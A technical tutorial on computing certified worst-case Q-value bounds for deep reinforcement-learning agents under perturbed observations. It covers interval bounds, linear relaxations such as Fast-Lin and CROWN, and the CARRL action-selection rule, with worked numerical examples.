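# Bounding worst-case Q-values in deep reinforcement learning: cheap and tight convex relaxations in certification and robust training

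## Q-values, perturbed observations and certified bounds

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many agents use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the current observation, such as the last few frames of a video game, and returns a score for each available action. This score, the Q-value, estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on if it takes that action. The agent takes the action with the highest score.

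Small changes to the observation can reorder the Q-values. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel in Atari Pong by at most one of its 255 brightness steps, and an ordinary deep Q-network went from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21.

They found those changes by searching, and a search can miss the worst case. A certified bound is a number that provably lies below (or above) the network's output for every change of a given size. Interval bounds need the least compute, roughly that of two ordinary evaluations of the network, but they tend to lie far from the true worst case. Linear relaxations need more compute and lie closer. Researchers use both kinds to check trained agents and to train new ones, and how much extra compute a tighter bound is worth depends on the use.

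### The decision process and its Q-values

A Markov decision process is the standard formal model of the agent's problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it is delayed. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the state.

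Zhang and colleagues analyse an example small enough to work out by hand. Three states, S1, S2 and S3, form a ring, and in each the agent can either stay or move to the next. Moving out of S1 gives a reward of 1, as does staying in S2 or S3, and every other action gives 0. With γ = 0.99, the best policy moves out of S1 and stays in S2 or S3, so it receives 1 at every step. Its discounted return from any starting state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

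The optimal Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ the next state. In S1, moving has Q-value 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and staying has Q-value 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99. In S2 and S3, staying has Q-value 100 and moving has 99. The greedy action is the one with the higher Q-value. The gap is only one point in a hundred because the Q-value of the worse action assumes optimal play after that one mistake.

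A table of Q-values is practical for three states but not for video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ with weights θ. The input was four consecutive game frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. It passed through two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 256 units, all using the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer had one unit per action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through the network scored every action.

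Training pulls each score towards a target. The agent stores its past transitions and replays random samples of them. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, the algorithm lowers the squared difference between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

The weights θ⁻ are an older copy of the network's weights, which later versions of the algorithm refresh at fixed intervals. The target is therefore mostly an estimate by a slightly older version of the same network, except when the game ends at $s'$, where the target is just $r$.

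### Acting on a false observation

An observation perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the environment's true state. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car with a slight GPS error. The car plans a route that would be safe from its estimated position, but it hits a wall because it is actually somewhere else.

A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) adds a perturbation set $B(s)$ for each state $s$ to the ordinary process. An adversary picks some $\hat s$ in $B(s)$ and shows it to the agent. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the environment moves from the true state $s$. In most experiments $B(s)$ holds every observation whose components each differ from those of $s$ by at most ε, the perturbation radius. A single radius suits pixels, which share one scale. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State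 Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each component its own radius, because a robot's inputs mix positions, angles and torques, and some of them may be known exactly.

Two older models resemble the perturbed-observation setting but don't capture it. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, and the uncertainty is in the environment's transition probabilities. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent gets imperfect observations, but their probabilities are fixed, so they cannot represent an adversary that picks the worst observation each time.

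For a fixed policy π the value under the strongest adversary obeys its own Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s') \right]$$

The policy acts on the perturbed observation $\hat s$, while the transition $p$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state $s$. Finding the strongest adversary against a given policy is itself an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the adversary's actions are the observations it can show and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. So a strongest adversary exists, and it can be deterministic.

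Finding the best policy against such an adversary is harder. Suppose the adversary in the three-state ring can show any state in place of any other. This gives it far more power than a small radius would, but it makes the difficulty easy to see.

| Policy | Value from S1, S2, S3 without attack | Value under the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
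| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |

The adversary shows S2 when the agent is in S1 and S1 when it is anywhere else, so the optimal policy of the ordinary process always chooses the wrong action and collects nothing. The other three policies ignore the observation, so a false one doesn't affect them, but none of the three is best from every state. Always staying is best from S2 and S3 but earns nothing from S1, where the coin-flip policy earns 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that no stationary policy (one that looks only at the present observation and never changes its rule) is at least as good as every other from all three states. An optimal stationary policy therefore need not exist in an SA-MDP. They suggest that another definition of optimality, or policies with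 memory, might solve this problem.

Q-learning ordinarily trains a Q-network toward a $Q^*$ whose greedy policy is optimal in every state. When an adversary perturbs the observations, such a policy may not exist.

### Around the true state, or around the observation

Papers use the same notation for two different perturbation sets. In the SA-MDP, the set is centred on the true state $s$ and contains every observation the adversary can show the agent. This suits an experimenter in a simulator, who knows $s$ and wants to learn how the agent will behave across those observations. Everett and colleagues centre the set on the received observation $o$, so it contains every state that may be the true one. They do this because their method runs inside the agent during operation, when only $o$ is available.

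If a coordinate's true value is 0.50 and the perturbation radius is 0.05, the adversary can show the agent any value from 0.45 to 0.55. If it shows 0.54, the agent can infer only that the true value lies between 0.49 and 0.59. These intervals overlap but differ, so a proof about one does not cover the other. The difference is larger when the perturbations are asymmetric. In their Pong experiment, Everett and colleagues let the adversary draw the ball up to a set number of pixels too low, so the agent's set of possible true states contains only balls at the drawn height or higher.

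When an adversary perturbs only the observation, the minimum of $Q(\hat s,a)$ over the set around $s$ is the lowest score the adversary can make the network output for action $a$. The action's true value does not change, because the environment still starts from $s$. The agent is harmed when these scores lead it to choose a worse action, and the harm is $Q(s,a)$ for the best action minus $Q(s,a)$ for the chosen one. Zhang and colleagues make this point against attacks that search for low-value observations, since the value of the observed state is not the value of taking the resulting action in the true state.

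The minimum of $Q(s,a)$ over the states $s$ in the set around $o$ is the lowest value that action $a$ could have, if the true state is in that set and the network's Q-values are right.

### Certified bound, exact minimum, attack

Whichever reading applies, three numbers matter for each action. For the set around $o$ they fall in a fixed order:

$$Q_l(o,a) \;\le\; \min_{s \in B(o)} Q(s,a) \;\le\; Q(s_{\text{found}},a)$$

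The middle term is the exact minimum of the network's output. If the set contains only a few inputs, as with the displaced Pong ball, running the network on each of them gives this minimum. For a continuous set the problem is NP-complete, which in practice rules out solving it at every step of an episode. The left term is the certified lower bound $Q_l$, which a relaxation of the network computes without evaluating individual inputs. The bound's looseness is the gap between $Q_l$ and the exact minimum.

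The right-hand term comes from an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the centre of the set and repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the output fastest, moving the point back into the set whenever it leaves. The final point is in the set, so the output there is only an upper bound on the minimum over the whole set. The network's output is not a convex function of its input, so the search can stop at a local minimum that is higher than the minimum over the whole set, and in some networks the gradient gives no useful direction.

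A policy can withstand several attacks without being robust, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a simulated walking robot trained by PPO, an ordinary policy-gradient method. The agent was not a Q-network, but the logic of attacks is the same. Without perturbation, its reward was about 4,620. Random noise at radius 0.05 reduced this to 4,480, an attack guided by the value network from training to 4,589, and one that tried to change the actions as much as possible to 4,469. A fourth attack, which first trained a new value network for the finished policy and then followed its gradient, reduced the reward to 914.

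Everett and colleagues report both certified bounds and sampled Q-values for a network that steered a robot past another moving agent, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision. Only the other agent's two position coordinates were uncertain, so they could sample the set of possible positions densely. For the sharpest right turn, at the largest radius they plotted, the lowest sampled Q-value was 0.3 and the certified lower bound was 0.16. The exact minimum lies between the two, probably close to 0.3 because the sampling was dense, so most of the 0.14 gap is probably looseness in the bound.

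Suppose an engineer accepts an action only if its Q-value stays above 0.2. Neither the certified bound of 0.16 nor the sampled value of 0.3 settles whether it does. A low certified bound can come from a fragile network or a crude relaxation, and the bound alone isn't enough to tell which. At a smaller radius, the same paper found bounds close to the sampled region, so the gap grows with the size of the perturbation set.

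### A bound on the output is not a bound on the reward

The inequality above applies to a function that a computer evaluates. Relating it to the reward an agent collects takes two more steps, and either can fail.

The three-state ring isolates one of them. Suppose the agent has the exact $Q^*$ and the set again contains all three states. The lowest Q-value is then 99 both for staying (in S1) and for moving (in S2 and S3), and these minima are exact. Yet an agent that acts greedily on what it is shown collects 0 under the strongest adversary. The 99 is correct for $Q^*$, which assumes that the agent plays perfectly forever after one wrong action. But the adversary attacks again at the next step, so the agent keeps making errors that each lose one point. A certified return, which is a proven lower bound on episode reward, has to account for the attack over time and requires separate methods.

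The second weak step is the learned Q-value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) compared the values that trained DQN agents predicted in six Atari games with the discounted rewards the agents then collected. The predictions ended consistently higher than the rewards, and extremely so in two games. This happens because the training target takes a maximum over actions, which tends to select those the network overrates. If all $m$ actions in a state are equally valuable and the network's errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. This is 1/3 with two actions and about 0.89 with 18, the largest number of actions in an Atari game.

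Their remedy, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current weights and scores it with the older copy:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

Double DQN brought predicted values much closer to the rewards the agent collected, but did not make them exact. A certified lower bound on an overestimated Q-value can be sound and still exceed anything the agent will ever earn. Overestimating all actions equally does not affect which one the agent chooses, because their ranking stays the same. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that the overestimation was uneven in practice, and in the two games where it was extreme, the agents' scores dropped as it began.

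Everett and colleagues derive their guarantees by assuming that training has reached $Q^*$, though they acknowledge later in the paper that it will not have done so exactly. They sketch a correction that subtracts α from each lower bound and adds it to each upper bound, if the network is everywhere within α of $Q^*$. The subtraction lowers every action's bound by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action is chosen, and it would turn a bound on the network's output into a bound on $Q^*$. But the correction requires a value for α, and they describe guaranteed convergence as a major open problem in deep learning.

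## Computing the bounds: intervals, linear relaxations and linear programs

A verifier, which is a program that computes certified bounds, has to cover every observation in the perturbation set at once. A network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two actions is small enough to do this by hand:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad Q(a_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + 1.5, \qquad Q(a_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$$

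At the observation (1, 0), both ReLU inputs equal 1, so the Q-values are 2.5 and 1 and the agent takes $a_1$. If each coordinate of the observation can change by up to 0.6, then $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and $x_2$ lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The agent keeps its action as long as the margin $Q(a_1) - Q(a_2)$ stays above zero.

With two ReLUs, the smallest margin is easy to find exactly by checking which are on. While both are on, the margin is $1.5 + (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 1.5 + 2x_2$, which is never below 0.3. If the first is off, then $x_1 < -x_2$, which keeps $z_2$ below 1.2 and the margin above 0.3. If the second is off, $Q(a_2)$ is 0 and the margin is at least 1.5. The exact minimum is therefore 0.3, reached at the observation (1.6, −0.6), where the Q-values are 2.5 and 2.2. Because this minimum is positive, no perturbation in the set changes the action.

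Checking every case does not scale, because each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact solver, can take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden units. Relaxations avoid the cases and compute a lower bound on the margin, here called the certified margin. A positive certified margin proves that the action is safe, but a negative one is inconclusive.

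### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps only a range for each unit, which it stores as a centre μ and a radius r. Through a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds $b$, they become

$$\mu_k = W\mu_{k-1} + b, \qquad r_k = |W|\, r_{k-1}$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. The unit's range then runs from $\mu_k - r_k$ to $\mu_k + r_k$. The absolute values mean that every input moves in whichever direction pushes the unit furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the ends of the output range, and the verifier turns these back into a centre and a radius for the next layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, prefer this form because it takes two matrix multiplications per layer, where tracking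 the two ends directly would take four. This is why IBP costs only about two ordinary passes through the network.

In the example, the inputs have centres (1, 0) and radii (0.6, 0.6). Both hidden units have centre 1 and radius 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so their values range from −0.2 to 2.2 before the ReLU and from 0 to 2.2 after it. $Q(a_1)$ therefore lies between 1.5 and 3.7, and $Q(a_2)$ between 0 and 2.2.

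Both ranges are exact. $Q(a_1)$ falls to 1.5 at the observation (0.4, −0.6), and $Q(a_2)$ rises to 2.2 at (1.6, −0.6). But the certified margin, 1.5 − 2.2 = −0.7, is a full point below the true margin of 0.3, because the two extremes need different values of $x_1$ and cannot occur at the same observation. For $z_1$ to be at or below 0 while $z_2$ is 2.2, $x_2$ would have to be −1.1 or lower, which is nearly twice the allowed change. IBP cannot rule out this combination because it records a range for each unit but not how the units move together.

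Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound slightly at the output. They subtract the two actions' rows of weights in the last layer and bound the single resulting output, rather than bounding the two outputs separately and then subtracting. If $Q(a_1) = h + 1$ and $Q(a_2) = h$ for a shared hidden unit $h$ between 0 and 2, separate ranges give a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the margin, while subtracting the weights first cancels $h$ and gives the correct value, 1. This doesn't change the bound in the worked network, where no hidden unit feeds both actions and the dependence that matters runs through the inputs, one layer further back.

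The same loss recurs at every layer of a deeper network, so IBP bounds on an arbitrary network are often very loose. Training a network on its own interval bounds can make them fairly tight.

### A line above and a line below

To keep the dependence on the inputs, a method must carry formulas through the network instead of ranges. This is easy for linear layers. A ReLU is also linear if its input is never negative, because it passes the input on unchanged, or if its input is never positive, because it outputs zero. Only an undecided ReLU, whose input ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, is nonlinear over its input range.

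On a plot of output $h$ against input $z$, the smallest convex region that contains the bent graph is a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l)$$

For both hidden units in the example, $l$ is −0.2 and $u$ is 2.2. The top edge has slope 2.2/2.4, or 11/12, and is 0.183 above the true output at $z = 0$.

A linear relaxation keeps the top edge and replaces the two lower edges by one line through the origin, $h \ge a z$. Fast-Lin (Weng and colleagues) gives this line the same slope as the top edge, $u/(u-l)$. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) generalised Fast-Lin to CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ. Any $a$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN's adaptive rule sets $a = 1$ when $u \ge |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise, which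 minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. In the example the rule gives $a = 1$ and an area of 0.02, against 0.22 for Fast-Lin's slope.

CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which it bounds with tangents and chords of the curve. Q-networks for Atari use ReLUs, so the triangle relaxation is the relevant one.

### Working back to the input

Once each unit has a lower and an upper line, the verifier works backwards from the quantity being bounded. It writes this quantity as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For a lower bound, it replaces each output that has a positive weight with that unit's lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with that unit's upper line. The bound is then a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Each of those inputs is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the verifier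 repeats the substitution until only the network's inputs remain.

For the margin in the example, the weight on $h_1$ is +1 and the weight on $h_2$ is −1. With Fast-Lin's slopes,

$$Q(a_1) - Q(a_2) \;\ge\; \tfrac{11}{12} z_1 - \tfrac{11}{12}(z_2 + 0.2) + 1.5 \;=\; \tfrac{11}{6}x_2 + 1.317$$

The input $x_1$ cancels because it raises both scores by the same amount and the scores are subtracted while $x_1$ is still a variable. The right-hand side has its minimum, 0.217, at $x_2 = -0.6$. This is positive, so the action is certified.

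In general, back-substitution ends in a linear function $A^\top x + \gamma$ that lies below the quantity everywhere in the perturbation set. Its minimum over a ball of radius ε around $x_0$ has a closed form:

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} \left(A^\top x + \gamma\right) \;=\; A^\top x_0 + \gamma - \epsilon\,\|A\|_q, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1$$

The $q$-norm is the dual of the $p$-norm. When ε limits each input separately, $p$ is infinite and $q$ is 1, so the penalty is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Everett and colleagues give each input its own radius and multiply each weight by its input's radius inside the norm.

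CROWN's adaptive slope gives $z_1$ as the lower line for $h_1$, and the bound becomes $\tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 + 1.317$. At the centre (1, 0) this equals 1.4. The absolute weights add up to 2, so the penalty is 1.2 and the certified margin is 0.20. That is slightly worse than Fast-Lin's 0.217, even though CROWN's line is much closer to the ReLU. With slope 1 the coefficients of $x_1$ no longer cancel, and the remaining $\tfrac{1}{12}$ adds to the penalty. Minimising the relaxation area at each unit is therefore a heuristic, and it doesn't guarantee the tightest bound on the output.

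The rule of thumb works well on larger networks. In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the certified radius, the largest radius at which the certified margin is still positive. They found it by binary search because the lines change with the radius. On image classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 units, adaptive slopes raised the average certified radius by 19 to 26% over Fast-Lin's. Computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, partly because CROWN needs separate sets of weights for the upper and lower bounds, while Fast-Lin's parallel lines let them share one set.

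In the worked network, the exact minimum stays positive up to a radius of 0.75. The certified radius is 0.683 for Fast-Lin, 0.667 for CROWN's adaptive slopes and 0.375 for IBP. At a radius of 0.375 no ReLU is undecided, so the linear bound is exact and gives a margin of 0.75, while IBP gives 0. IBP can be loose even then, because the linear relaxations lose accuracy only at undecided ReLUs, but IBP can lose it elsewhere too.

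### One score or the difference of two

A linear relaxation can still be looser than IBP for some quantities. For $Q(a_1)$ alone, IBP gives a lower bound of 1.5, which is exact. Fast-Lin's lower line gives $\tfrac{11}{12}z_1 + 1.5$, and since $z_1$ can fall to −0.2, the certified lower bound is 1.317. With CROWN's slope of 1, the bound is 1.3. Both lines fall below zero for negative inputs, where the ReLU outputs zero, and nothing offsets that gap in a bound on a single output.

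Bounding the two scores separately with Fast-Lin and then subtracting gives 1.317 − 2.2 = −0.883, which is worse than IBP's −0.7. The linear relaxation improves on IBP here only because the subtraction happens before the minimum is taken. In practice, this takes very little computation. The verifier replaces the last layer's weights with the difference between the two actions' rows, as the CROWN paper suggests in a footnote, and bounds one number. A Q-network with 18 actions has 17 such differences, one for each action other than the greedy one.

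When a method needs a lower bound on a single score, the verifier can compute both kinds of bound and keep the higher one, which is valid because both are certified.

The slope of the lower line can also be chosen. For $Q(a_1)$ alone the best slope is 0, which brings the linear bound back to 1.5. For the margin, a slope of $a$ gives a bound of $a - 0.7$ up to $a = 11/12$ and $0.4 - 0.2a$ beyond that. The best margin bound is therefore 0.217, at Fast-Lin's slope of 11/12, whereas a slope of 0 gives −0.7, the same as IBP. No fixed rule can choose the best slope for both quantities. But every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so a program can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the bound. The bound is certified at every step, so the program can stop at any time.

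### Bounds for the hidden layers

The lines at each ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so a verifier must compute limits on every hidden unit before it can bound the output. In the example, IBP gives exact limits because each unit in the single hidden layer is a weighted sum of the inputs. IBP's limits are generally not exact in deeper layers, and most of the computation in the tighter methods goes into bounding those layers.

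Full CROWN, like Fast-Lin, runs back-substitution from every unit in every hidden layer, starting with the shallowest. For a network of $m$ layers with $n$ units each, this takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ operations. An ordinary pass takes about $mn^2$, so full CROWN takes as much computation as roughly one pass for each of the $mn$ hidden units. IBP+backward (also called CROWN-IBP) uses interval bounds for all the hidden layers and runs back-substitution only from the output. It needs the interval pass plus one backward pass for each quantity it bounds.

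To see how much the easily computed hidden limits loosen a bound, suppose the difference $d = Q(a_1) - Q(a_2)$ is the input to one more ReLU. The exact maximum of that ReLU's output is 2.7.

- IBP puts $d$ between −0.7 and 3.7, so its upper bound on the output is 3.7.
- IBP+backward starts from the same range, which makes the new ReLU undecided. The top edge of its triangle adds slack, and with Fast-Lin's slopes the upper bound comes to 2.93.
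- Full back-substitution first finds that $d$ lies between 0.217 and 2.783. The new ReLU is therefore always on, needs no relaxation, and has an upper bound of 2.78.

IBP+backward achieves most of the improvement from 3.7 to 2.7 with a small fraction of the computation. However, the interval pass wrongly classifies some ReLUs as undecided, and each of these adds looseness that back-substitution cannot remove.

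Loss fusion further reduces the computation needed for training. The training loss of a classifier with $K$ classes depends on $K - 1$ margins, and IBP+backward would need a backward pass for each, or 999 passes for a thousand classes. Loss fusion treats the loss as an extra final layer of the network and bounds that single number with one backward pass. The usual cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of one plus a sum of exponentials of the margins. Since the logarithm is increasing, an upper bound on the sum gives an upper bound on the loss. A line bounds each exponential from above, much as one does for each ReLU. The total computation falls to about three ordinary passes, close to that of IBP, and the bounds remain much tighter than IBP's. A Q-network has at most 17 differences to bound in an Atari game, so it has less to gain from fusion than a classifier with many classes. In most methods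 its loss also differs from cross-entropy and would need different linear bounds.

### The linear program and the limit of single units

Using a single lower line loosens the triangle relaxation. The full linear program keeps all three edges at every undecided ReLU, and a solver finds the lowest margin consistent with them. Everett and colleagues order the bounds as exact minimum ≥ linear program ≥ Fast-Lin, where Fast-Lin is the greedy bound from a single pair of lines. They also point to work showing that several methods based on dual problems, geometric shapes called zonotopes, or linear bounds give similar or identical numbers because they all solve this program approximately.

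In the worked network, the linear program gives 0.217 for the margin, the same as Fast-Lin. The solver's worst point is the observation (0.6, −0.6), where $z_2$ is 1.2. The true output of that ReLU is also 1.2, but the top edge of the triangle allows 1.283. This difference of 0.083 accounts for the whole gap between 0.217 and the exact margin of 0.3.

No choice of lines can close this gap, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$. Any convex relaxation that replaces each ReLU separately must contain the triangle, and a larger region can only give an equal or lower minimum. So with given limits on the hidden units, the linear program gives the tightest bound of any relaxation of this kind, and optimised slopes can at most match it. Tighter hidden limits shrink the triangles and raise this ceiling on the bound, but do not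 remove it.

Bounds tighter than this ceiling require constraints that tie several units together, or splitting. In the example, splitting on the second ReLU is enough. If the second ReLU is on, its output equals $z_2$ exactly, and CROWN's slope for the first ReLU gives a lower bound of $1.5 + 2x_2$, which is at least 0.3. If the second ReLU is off, its output is 0, and the same slope gives a lower bound of 1.3. The smaller of the two bounds, 0.3, is the exact minimum. This split requires two bound computations instead of one, and the number of computations multiplies with further splits in a large network.

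Weng and colleagues proved a different kind of limit, which applies to every polynomial-time algorithm. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of 0.99 ln $n$ of the size of the smallest perturbation that changes a ReLU network's decision, where $n$ is the number of units. Size here means the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. For 10,000 units, the factor is about 9. The theorem concerns the worst possible network, so a particular network may be much easier.

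### Tightness against cost

The table uses Fast-Lin's slopes for every method that needs a fixed slope. With full back-substitution, CROWN's adaptive slopes would give 0.20 for the margin and 2.80 for the extra ReLU.

| Method | Certified margin (exact: 0.3) | Upper bound on the extra ReLU (exact: 2.7) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.7 | 3.7 | About two ordinary passes |
| IBP+backward | 0.217 | 2.93 | Interval pass plus one backward pass per bounded difference; about three passes in all with loss fusion |
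| Full back-substitution (Fast-Lin, CROWN) | 0.217 | 2.78 | Roughly one pass per hidden unit |
| Optimised slopes | 0.217 | 2.78 | Back-substitution again at every step of the search |
| Full linear program | 0.217 | 2.78 | A solver run for every bound |
| Exact methods | 0.3 | 2.7 | Exponential in the worst case |

The middle rows usually differ more than they do for this small network. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin and a second fast method with linear programs on larger networks. The certified radii were within 35% of each other, usually within about 10%, and the fast methods ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. On small networks, where Reluplex could compute the exact radius, the fast methods ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but their radii were two to three times too small. So on those small networks, most of the looseness came from relaxing the ReLUs at all, and little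 came from using two lines instead of the linear program's triangle.

For an agent, a tighter bound matters only if it changes a decision. Everett and colleagues chose actions in their collision-avoidance task by comparing certified lower bounds, once with Fast-Lin and once with the full linear program. At radii below 0.1, the two methods selected the same action on more than 99% of the steps in 60 episodes, and they disagreed more often at larger radii. The network had two layers of 64 units and only two uncertain inputs, which is an easy case for any relaxation. A forward pass with Fast-Lin bounds for all 11 actions took 1.85 milliseconds on one processor, compared with 0.30 milliseconds without the bounds. It took only about six times as long, a factor far below the number of hidden units, because the computer handles many backward passes as a single matrix multiplication, which works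 well until the matrices become large.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026, and an Atari-sized network

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) divides current verifiers into complete ones, which compute exact bounds and can take exponential time, and incomplete ones, which relax the network. The strongest verifiers usually combine the two in branch and bound. The verifier relaxes the network, and if the certified margin is negative, it splits the problem in two, for example at an undecided ReLU. It drops each branch whose margin is positive and keeps splitting the others. The worked network needed one split, but a hard instance can need so many that the verifier runs out of time.

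The size of network these tools can handle depends on the method and on the number of undecided ReLUs. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the time and memory demands of both IBP and convex relaxation make them infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, citing work from 2020 to 2022. This is a fair warning for full back-substitution, but it is too strong for IBP. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to train networks with up to 230,000 hidden units and a classifier on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. The classifier's bounds were feasible to compute but mostly useless, since it had no certified correct answer for 93.87% of the test images at a radius of one brightness step in 255.

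A common Atari Q-network falls in the lower part of this range. It takes the same frames as the network of Mnih and colleagues but has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 channels, followed by fully connected units. The convolutional layers contain 12,800, 5,184 and 3,136 ReLUs, and the fully connected part brings the total to about 22,000, between the 8,300 hidden units of Gowal and colleagues' smallest network and the 47,000 of their medium-sized one. The Atari network's input is larger than theirs, with 7,056 numbers for one frame and 28,224 for four, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 colour image.

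For this network, IBP takes two passes per observation, and IBP+backward adds at most 17 backward passes, which a graphics processor can run together. Both are fast enough to compute for every state in every training batch. Full back-substitution needs far more computation and memory. Working back from the 5,184 units of the second convolutional layer to the 12,800 units below produces a weight for every pair of units, or about 66 million weights per observation. Stored in full as 32-bit numbers, these take up 265 megabytes, so a training batch of 32 observations would need about 8.5 gigabytes for this step alone. Convolutions leave many of the weights at zero, and a careful program can exploit that, but the third layer and the fully connected units need their own backward passes too. Full CROWN is therefore suited to checking selected states of a finished agent, since running it at every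 training step would take a great deal of computation.

Exact verification of a whole episode is even harder. Gowal and colleagues gave a commercial solver up to ten minutes for each image. When it ran out of time, they used a linear program, and if that also failed, they counted the image as open to attack. At ten minutes per decision, verifying an episode of 1,000 decisions would take about a week.

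Whether an exact solver finishes early depends on the number of undecided ReLUs, because it has to branch over them. Training a network only for reward does not encourage a low number. Training against certified bounds tends to produce networks that are easier to verify, as Melis and colleagues note, while networks trained only on attacks are hard to verify even when they withstand the attacks well.

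## Choosing the action with the best certified worst case

When a verifier fails to certify the greedy action, the agent still has to act. A program that labels photographs can attach a warning to a doubtful label, but a robot facing a pedestrian has to steer somewhere. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used certified bounds to choose the action. Their method, CARRL, adds a step to a trained DQN and leaves its weights alone. At each observation $o$ it computes a certified lower bound on every action's Q-value, over all the true states that could lie behind $o$. The agent then takes the action with the highest bound:

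$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a\, Q_l(o,a)$$

When the perturbation radius is zero, the bounds equal the Q-values and the rule chooses the ordinary greedy action. Training needs only clean observations, so an engineer can add CARRL to an existing agent. Zhang and colleagues use bounds to check that the greedy action stays the same across the perturbation set, whereas CARRL may choose a different action. Everett and colleagues extended the method in 2020 with proofs, an Atari test and a comparison with a tighter relaxation.

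### A radius for each input

In the collision-avoidance task, only two of the network's 11 inputs, those that hold the other agent's position, have a nonzero radius. Using the same radius for every input would also treat the robot's own goal as uncertain, which lowers the bounds without adding any protection.

Everett and colleagues suggest taking the radius from the sensor's datasheet. If the measurement error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no finite radius covers every error, so they propose 2σ, which covers about 95% of errors in one input at one step. With two independent inputs, both errors stay within 2σ about 91% of the time, and the chance that they do so at each of 50 steps is below 1%. An agent with a 2σ radius will therefore probably act outside its guarantee at some point in a long episode.

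The radius the agent assumes (the defence radius) can differ from the one the adversary uses (the attack radius). The guarantees hold only if the defence radius is at least as large as the attack radius, since otherwise the true state can lie outside the set.

### When a loose bound still picks the right action

The network from the earlier example has $Q(a_1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5$ and $Q(a_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the observation (1.6, −0.9), the scores are 2.2 and 2.5, so a DQN takes $a_2$. With a radius of 0.6 on both inputs, the true $x_1$ may be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.2, and the true $x_2$ anywhere from −1.5 to −0.3. Over this set, the minimum of $Q(a_2)$ is 1.3, at the state (1.0, −0.3), and the minimum of $Q(a_1)$ is 1.5, at (1.0, −1.5), for example. With exact minima, the rule takes $a_1$ because its minimum is higher.

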